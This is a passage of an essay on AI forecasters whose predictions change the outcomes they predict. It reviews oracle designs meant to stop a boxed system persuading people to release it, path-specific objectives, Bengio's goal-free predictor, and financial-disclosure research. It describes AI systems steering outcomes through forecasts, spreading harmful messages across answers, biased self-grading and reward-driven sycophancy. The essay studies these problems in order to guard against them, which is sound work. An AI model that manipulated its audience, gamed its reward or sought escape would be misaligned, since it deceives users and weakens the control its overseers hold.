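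Holtman suggests hiding answers only in the system's model of the world, where people always see a blank screen. Real clients would then receive every answer. But the system would have to predict a situation it had never observed, perhaps by learning from occasions when people received answers to unrelated questions.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's network had one hidden layer of 128 neurons, and there seems to be no published test of the full design on a large language model. Training large models on settled questions offers some of the same protection, but it doesn't teach them to answer unsettled questions as if nobody will read the answers. Betley and colleagues' results suggest that we shouldn't assume the models will do this anyway.

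### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can only choose from a list of answers that its designers consider safe, such as "yes" and "no". People read every answer, and the oracle's reward depends on how well the answer turns out. The idea is that an AI system can't persuade people to release it with a single word.

This allows questions that the counterfactual oracle can't handle. For example, a client could ask which of several research projects to fund, then fund the chosen project and another picked at random, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. The client has to read the oracle's answer for this to work.

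The short list does much less to prevent steering. In the bank-run example, a forecast in whole percentage points is enough to decide whether the bank survives, though it carries less than seven bits of information. Even a choice between 10 and 90 per cent would be enough. Byrd's trading agent set the tone of its posts with a single number, though how much the agent gained by doing so is uncertain.

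Armstrong and O'Rourke recognise this limit. They recommend questions whose best answer stays the same when people read the oracle's answer, and warn against questions where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely. So before asking, the client has to know something about how the audience will react.

The design also assumes that the oracle maximizes only the reward for its next answer. Otherwise it could spread a dangerous message over many individually safe answers. Two oracles that each supply half of a longer answer create the same risk, unless the client can check and reward the first half before asking for the second.

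Developers already restrict large models to fixed lists of answers when they use them to sort messages or grade text, so the restriction is practical. However, a client who receives only "yes" can't examine the reasoning, and letting the oracle explain its answers would give it far more opportunity to persuade.

### Treating the effect of an answer as fixed

A developer can also let people read every answer but calculate the reward as if the answer had not affected them. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) describes a general way to do this. The developer draws a diagram of causes and effects, marks the part of the world that the system should have no reason to change, and chooses a baseline action. The reward is then calculated as if the marked part had responded to the baseline action, so the system gets credit only for effects that don't pass through that part.

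In the crowdfunding example, the marked part is the backers' behaviour. Suppose the baseline is a published forecast of 50 per cent, after which 55 per cent of campaigns would succeed. The objective scores every possible forecast against that 55 per cent, so a forecast of 55 per cent scores best. Publishing it raises the true probability to 56.5 per cent, but the site gets no credit for the increase.

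The choice of baseline connects several of these designs. If the baseline is a blank page, the best forecast is the one a counterfactual oracle would give. If the site makes each new forecast the next baseline, the process is ordinary retraining, and the forecasts approach the fixed point of 57.1 per cent.

The calculation is easy for a forecast of one number. It is harder for a chatbot, because the developer would have to estimate how a user would have rated an answer if it had not changed the user's mood or opinions. That requires a much better model of people than the simulated users in Williams and colleagues' experiments. No one seems to have published a test of a path-specific objective on a large language model.

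A path-specific objective also gives no credit for good influence, such as a warning that persuades people to leave before a storm, and it does not stop accidental influence. Krueger and colleagues distinguish a system with no reason to change people's preferences from one with a reason to preserve them. They often prefer the first, because people should be free to change their minds when they hear a good argument.

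Training towards a performatively stable model is easier, because the developer only has to keep fitting the model to new data. Fybish and Susnjak describe this retraining as the main response to the problem in practice. A developer who relies on it assumes that the process converges and that nobody selects among versions by their live results, and gives up control over which fixed point the system reaches.

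*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) extends the theory to language model systems that help generate and select their own training data, and treats stability as a sensible target for them. But stability is weaker protection for these systems than for a forecaster whose errors eventually show up in real outcomes. A model that learns mostly from text it wrote or chose could be stable because it keeps confirming its own mistakes.

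### A predictor without goals

The most ambitious proposal is to build a system that has no preferences about the future. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) describes such a system, called "Scientist AI", which would generate explanations of the available evidence, weigh them by Bayesian probability and use them to estimate the probability of any answer to a question. In theory, each question has one correct probability given the evidence, so the system has no freedom to choose an answer for the effect it would have.

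Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop the argument further in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, requiring training to depend only on a fixed set of data and prior assumptions, never on what happens after people read the predictions. A developer couldn't even use live accuracy to choose among saved versions of the predictor, so there would be no selection step like the one in population-based training. Later outcomes could enter the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary observations.

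They also want to keep the predictor from picking up human goals. A model that learns to continue human writing may learn to imitate salesmanship and self-interest. If an author writes that a share is cheap, the training data would instead record that the author made this claim, and the predictor would separately estimate whether it is true.

Published predictions would still affect people. Bengio and colleagues propose asking the predictor what would happen if a given forecast were published. In the bank-run example, it could report the true probability of a run after each possible forecast. A separate program would find the three forecasts that would be accurate if published, 10, 60 and 90 per cent, and choose among them by explicit rules that people can inspect. If no forecast were exactly right, the program could choose one with the smallest error.

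This moves the power to decide what happens to the bank from the trained model to whoever writes the rules. A sensible newspaper would choose 10 per cent, but an owner who had shorted the bank's shares could write a rule that favours 90. The safety argument doesn't cover such deliberate misuse of an honest predictor.

The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

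P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

The chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most R times C. R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any level of training error, before training favours some over others. C is the most by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training never rewards harm. They don't measure either number for a real system.

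The argument is strongest for elaborate plans, such as an AI system gradually deceiving its operators, and weaker for steering that makes money in a market. Biasing a single forecast by a few points might be enough to move a share price, and doesn't require a long series of matching errors.

The design also means giving up reinforcement learning on real-world results, which is how developers train many of today's most capable systems. It is still a design, and the 2026 paper describes what converting ordinary text into recorded claims must achieve without giving a finished method for doing it.

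The 2025 proposal's short-term plan is to fine-tune an existing leading model as a guardrail that estimates whether another system's action could cause harm. The guardrail might inherit that model's biases. When Betley and colleagues asked coding agents to grade answers, Anthropic's Claude Code gave higher marks to those labelled as an older Claude model's than to those labelled as GPT-4o's, although the same model had written them all. OpenAI's Codex favoured the answers labelled as GPT-4o's on one of two sets. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex.

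## Disclosure, separation and holding periods

Even with better scoring rules and training methods, an operator can still trade on what an honest system publishes. Regulators have faced the same problem with human publishers. They usually require publishers to disclose their stakes, sometimes separate the people who write from the people who trade, and occasionally restrict how soon a publisher can trade after publishing.

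### Experiments on disclosure

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found that disclosure can make advice worse. They asked 147 students to play either advisors or estimators in a game about the value of six jars of coins. Advisors could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators read an advisor's suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned more for accurate estimates.

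In one group, advisors also earned more when the estimates were accurate. In the other two, they earned more when the estimates were too high, and in one of these a note in large bold type disclosed this to the estimator. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| | Shared interest | Conflict, hidden | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Excess over advisor's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
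| Estimator's average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Advisor's pay per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisors with a conflict of interest exaggerated more than twice as much when the estimator knew about the conflict. Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons. Advisors may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, an effect known as moral licensing. They may also exaggerate to offset the discount they expect the estimator to apply.

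The evidence that disclosure hurt the estimators is weaker. Their errors were clearly larger, but the fall in their pay just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Most people also undervalued the coins, so a hidden exaggeration sometimes brought an estimate closer to the truth.

Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes a second study with a more familiar subject, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Each advisor kept the same partner for all four rounds. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisors suggested about $204,000 when they had no conflict, $236,000 when they had a hidden one and $255,000 when they had to write out a disclosure by hand.

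Cain, Loewenstein and Moore returned to the subject in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), and Sunita Sah repeated their main study in 2019. Like them, she found that disclosure made advice more biased, but she found little or no evidence that it made recipients' estimates higher or less accurate.

Other experiments have produced conflicting results even on how disclosure affects advisors. In *Disclosing advisor's interests neither helps nor hurts*, deceptive advice was equally common with and without disclosure, and advisors did not think disclosure made deception more acceptable. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, found that concern for reputation reduced bias only when advisors did not have to disclose their conflict. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt the experiments that are more favourable to disclosure,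 because many of them make it unrealistically obvious that the advisor is lying on purpose.

The most useful result for policy may be that disclosure works better when advisors can avoid the conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) had advisors tell partners how many dots were filled in a grid of 900, of which the partners could see only nine. When advisors could not avoid the conflict, they overstated the number by an average of 92 dots with disclosure and 29 without it.

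In the second experiment, advisors could choose to earn money for accuracy instead. Of those who would not have to disclose a conflict of interest, 63 per cent chose to have one, compared with 33 per cent of those who would. With disclosure, the average overstatement was 8 dots rather than 62, and partners were more than twice as likely to get the answer right. A third experiment found that voluntary disclosure worked about as well as compulsory disclosure, although partners in that experiment learned when an advisor had chosen not to disclose.

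The way these experiments paid advisors may have encouraged exaggeration. A coin advisor's bonus stopped growing once the estimate was more than $5 too high, and a dot advisor earned the full $10 once the partner's estimate was 100 dots too high. An advisor with a target like this has to exaggerate more if the audience will discount the advice.

Disclosure could make a publisher with an accuracy score more honest, even if it makes one without a score less so. The drug analyst with 1,000 shares did best by reporting 40 per cent when the truth was 30. If disclosure made traders half as responsive to the forecast, the best report would fall to 35 per cent, because each point of exaggeration would earn half as much from the shares but carry the same accuracy penalty.

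### What an AI publisher would have to disclose

At a minimum, the operator would have to disclose the direction and size of its position, when it expects to close that position, and any share it will receive of someone else's trading profits. A vague warning probably isn't enough. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students estimated figures such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50 per cent too high or too low. Some read that the suggestion came from someone who might be trying to influence them, and others read whether that person was pushing their estimates up or down. None of the warnings had a significant effect.

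The system may not need to know any of this. A prompt that tells a system to mention its operator's short position could bias its forecasts, as the mention of a bet did in Betley and colleagues' tests. Having a separate program attach the notice after the system finishes writing would be safer.

Disclosing the reward is harder. "We trained this model partly on users' ratings" is true and relevant, but a reader can't tell from it whether a particular answer is too optimistic, or by how much. Such a disclosure would also miss biases that nobody rewarded. An operator could instead publish measurements, such as how much the system's forecasts change on average when a prompt mentions that the operator would gain from a high forecast. People would still struggle to correct for the measured bias, but a program that reads the forecasts could do it automatically.

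A trading agent may have no advance plan for its operator to disclose. Byrd's agent chose its next trade about every 30 seconds, and its operator could not have known in advance when it would sell. The operator could still report the agent's past behavior, for example that it had closed most of its positions within an hour of posting.

Readers would also need to know when the operator has no stake. If every AI publisher had to state its operator's position, including "none", operators who wanted people to trust their forecasts would have a reason to avoid trading. Disclosure worked this way in Sah and Loewenstein's experiments, but the advisors mostly gave ethical reasons for refusing the conflict, so a trading firm might give up much less of its trading.

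### Separating research from trading

Since the scandals of the early 2000s, banks have separated research from the business that profits from it. According to Cain, the energy company Enron paid investment banks $323 million in underwriting fees between 1986 and 2001. Less than a month before it filed for bankruptcy, 11 of the 16 analysts who followed it still rated its shares a "buy" or "strong buy". Across the market, "buy" recommendations outnumbered "sell" recommendations by 6 to 1 in the early 1990s and by 50 to 1 by the end of the decade.

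In 2003, ten large banks agreed to pay about $1.4 billion in a settlement with US regulators. The banks had to keep analysts physically apart from investment bankers, give the two groups separate reporting lines, and stop bankers from influencing analysts' pay. The same year, the SEC introduced Regulation Analyst Certification, which requires analysts to certify in each report that it accurately reflects their personal views, and to disclose whether any of their pay relates to the specific recommendation.

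Bias fell after these reforms but did not disappear. Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, found that analysts were no longer more likely to recommend a company's shares because their bank had ties to it. But analysts at banks with such ties were still reluctant to issue negative recommendations, and recommendations overall became less informative.

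Share prices had also collapsed, which could have made analysts gloomier without any new rules. *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller, 2017) found that bias towards a bank's own clients fell substantially at the banks that had settled, but persisted at other banks. Both groups faced the same market and the same certification rule, so certification alone probably did little. The settlement also brought fines and bad publicity, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the barriers.

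The simplest barrier for an AI publisher would be to run the publishing and trading systems on separate computers, with no shared memory and a log of every message between them. This is easier to inspect than a barrier between people, who can talk without leaving a record. But it fails if both systems run on the same model. The trading copy could generate its own article about a company, which would roughly match what the publishing copy is about to publish, and trade on it without any leaked message for an auditor to find.

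Using different models would reduce this problem, but the barrier must also keep the trading component from influencing the posts. Byrd's language model could not see the portfolio, but its posts were still not independent because the trading component set their tone.

An operator that owns both the publishing and trading systems can get round almost any technical barrier between them. Suppose it blocks all communication between the two, but each month keeps the version of the publishing system whose reports were followed by the highest trading profits. After enough months, the reports could help the trading system make money even if neither system has any information about the other. The equivalent of the banks' rule on pay would therefore be a ban on using trading results to train, select or configure the publishing system. Legal separation between companies has the same weakness if money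 still passes between them, as it did when Hindenburg took a share of a hedge fund's profits.

Analyst certification has no obvious equivalent for AI systems, because it is unclear what a model's personal view would be. An operator could instead certify that the published forecast matches the one the system gives when the prompt doesn't reveal who would gain, and let an auditor check this by rerunning both prompts.

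### The 2020 petition on rapid closing

In *Petition for Rulemaking on Short and Distort* (February 2020), Coffee and Mitts asked the SEC for two rules on activist short sellers. Ten other securities law experts signed the petition, including a former SEC general counsel.

The first rule would require short sellers who announce a position to update the announcement when it is no longer true. They would have 24 hours or until the start of the next trading day, whichever came later. Buying call options to offset a short position would also require an update, because the seller would no longer gain from a fall in the share price. The second rule would make clear that closing a position soon after publishing a report, without having disclosed the plan to do so, can be scalping.

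The petition expressly rejects a minimum holding period, although Mitts had defended a rule in a separate paper that traders hold until the market reaches a consensus on a share's value. The petition instead proposes a safe harbour, which would protect anyone who closes a short position at or below their published valuation from liability for scalping. An activist who had called a $50 share worth $35 could safely cover at $35, but one who covered at $45 would need to have disclosed the plan to do so.

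The safe harbour would discourage activists from publishing extreme targets that they never expect the price to reach. But protection depends on whether the trades match the valuation, not on whether the valuation is honest. If an activist falsely claimed that the $35 share was worth $20 and panic selling pushed the price down to $20, the activist could cover at that price within the safe harbour, although other laws against false statements would still apply.

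The deadline for updates also looks too long. Andrew Left sold his Nvidia holding within two hours of his tweet, so an update the next day would have come too late for many of his readers. It would help even less against software that trades every few seconds.

The SEC's file, *Comments on Request for rulemaking on Short and Distort*, lists only two comments, one from the National Investor Relations Institute and one from Carson Block of Muddy Waters, who sent his critique of Mitts's research. Block wrote that the proposed rules would "significantly curtail the industry". The law firm Pomerantz (2022) argued that such rules would stop short sellers from profiting from their research.

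That objection seems too strong for a rule that allows any trade the author has disclosed, but it is more convincing against a compulsory holding period. Suppose an activist has made $5 a share on the first day, the price is now $45, and the activist must hold the position for another month. If the share's quarterly returns have a standard deviation of 25 per cent, its price could easily move by $6.50 in that month, which is more than the gain. Large funds can spread this risk over many positions, but a small firm with one report might decide not to publish. Coffee and Mitts acknowledge that managing risk and needing cash are legitimate reasons to close early.

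Two years after the petition, the SEC proposed different rules from those the petitioners had requested. Large short sellers would report their positions confidentially each month, and brokers would mark orders that close short positions. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The SEC Acts on Short-and-Distort Petition* (2022), Mitts welcomed this as a direct response to the petition, because investigators could compare a short seller's purchases on a given day with its public statements. Neither proposal created a duty to update or defined rapid closing as scalping.

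The SEC adopted the reporting rule in October 2023 without the order-marking requirement. Industry groups sued, accusing the SEC of ignoring the combined economic effect of this rule and a separate rule on share lending (Morgan Lewis, *Short Sale Reporting on Form SHO Compliance Date Further Extended to 2028*, 2025). In August 2025 the Fifth Circuit sent both rules back to the agency. Short sellers now have until January 2028 to comply (Akin Gump, *SEC Extends Compliance Date for Short Sale Reporting Rule to 2028*, 2025). The SEC may weaken the rule before then, but Congress required some version of it in 2010 (Bloomberg Law, *SEC Eyes Changes to Short Sale Rule After Hedge Funds’ Court Win*). So far, Left's prosecution has changed what short sellers disclose more than the petition has.

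Fixed waiting periods have applied to some publishers. From 2002, US brokerage rules barred analysts from trading a company's shares from 30 days before a report on it until five days after. Regulators later dropped the fixed dates and required firms to write their own policies, but kept a general ban on analysts trading against their own recommendations. Analysts can accept these limits because they earn salaries, whereas many activist short sellers earn money from their research only by trading on it.

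### Company policies and prediction markets

AI companies' rules on trading mostly concern employees who know secrets. In March 2026, Semafor asked more than 100 companies, banks, law firms and hedge funds about prediction markets and found that few had explicit rules. OpenAI was an exception, having recently banned employees from using confidential information to bet on platforms such as Polymarket and Kalshi. It also fired an employee over such bets, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*.

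Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026* cites reports that Anthropic was considering requiring ordinary employees, as well as executives, to sell shares through preset plans once it goes public. Preset plans limit an employee's control over when and how much to sell. They would restrain a publisher less, because it could commit to selling on a set date and then publish its forecast the day before.

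The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees prediction markets, issued an advisory in March 2026 and asked for comments on possible new rules, according to Proskauer's *Do Your Insider Trading Policies Cover the Prediction Markets?*. By July, the CFTC and federal prosecutors in New York had both brought insider trading cases, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Prediction Markets and Insider Trading* (2026) calls landmark actions. Gizmodo reports, however, that the platforms Polymarket and Kalshi have courted people with inside information because their bets make prices more accurate.

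An insider can easily influence the outcomes of some of these markets as well as predict them. Davis Wright Tremaine mentions contracts on what a chief executive will say during an earnings call, which the executive can decide by saying a single word. US law bars regulated exchanges from listing contracts that people can readily manipulate, but how easy a contract is to manipulate may depend on who publishes predictions about its outcome. A contract on next month's share price might seem safe until a widely trusted AI system starts forecasting that price.

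A policy against misusing an employer's secrets also doesn't restrict the employer. If an AI company owns its model's unpublished forecasts, an employee who bets on them is stealing information, but the company might be free to trade on them itself, subject to the laws on fraud and manipulation. No single platform has a record of every bet, either. Someone could post an influential forecast on Metaculus, which scores forecasters instead of taking their bets, and hold a position on the same question at Kalshi.

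### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Can outsiders detect a breach? | Does honest work stay profitable? | Does it cover gains other than trading profit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Only with access to trading records | Usually, at some cost in trust | Yes, but readers may not know how to adjust |
| Separation | With difficulty if both sides use one model | Only if someone else pays for the research | Yes, if it extends to training |
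| Holding period | Yes, if regulators can see all linked accounts | Often, but with more risk | No |

Detecting a breach of any of these rules depends on knowing who controls which account. An operator could obey a holding period in one account while betting the other way in another, or leave the trading to a partner. The operator could also avoid reporting rules for large positions by spreading its trades over hundreds of small accounts.

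Disclosure is the least burdensome remedy for honest publishers, but it can reduce trust in them. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, found in experiments with 1,766 people that advisors lost trust by disclosing a conflict even when their advice was good. Disclosure may also hurt bad advisors less than expected. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, in *The Burden of Disclosure*, found that people who distrusted advice after a disclosure could still feel pressure to follow it, to avoid frustrating the advisor's interests. This pressure might be weaker when the advisor is a chatbot, but their experiments didn't test that.

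Separation costs activist short sellers the most, because trading profits pay for their research. An AI company that already earns money from subscriptions could more easily afford to agree not to trade on the subjects its system forecasts. A trading ban is also easier to check than a barrier inside one company, since an auditor only has to look for trading positions and not for influence across the barrier.

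Disclosure, separation and holding periods, as regulators apply them to people, would not have prevented the sycophantic update to GPT-4o. OpenAI had no trading position to disclose or hold, and the gain was a higher reward in training. Separation would help only if it kept users' reactions to answers out of the training signal. Developers would then lose some useful feedback, because users give a thumbs-down to wrong answers as well as to unwelcome true ones.
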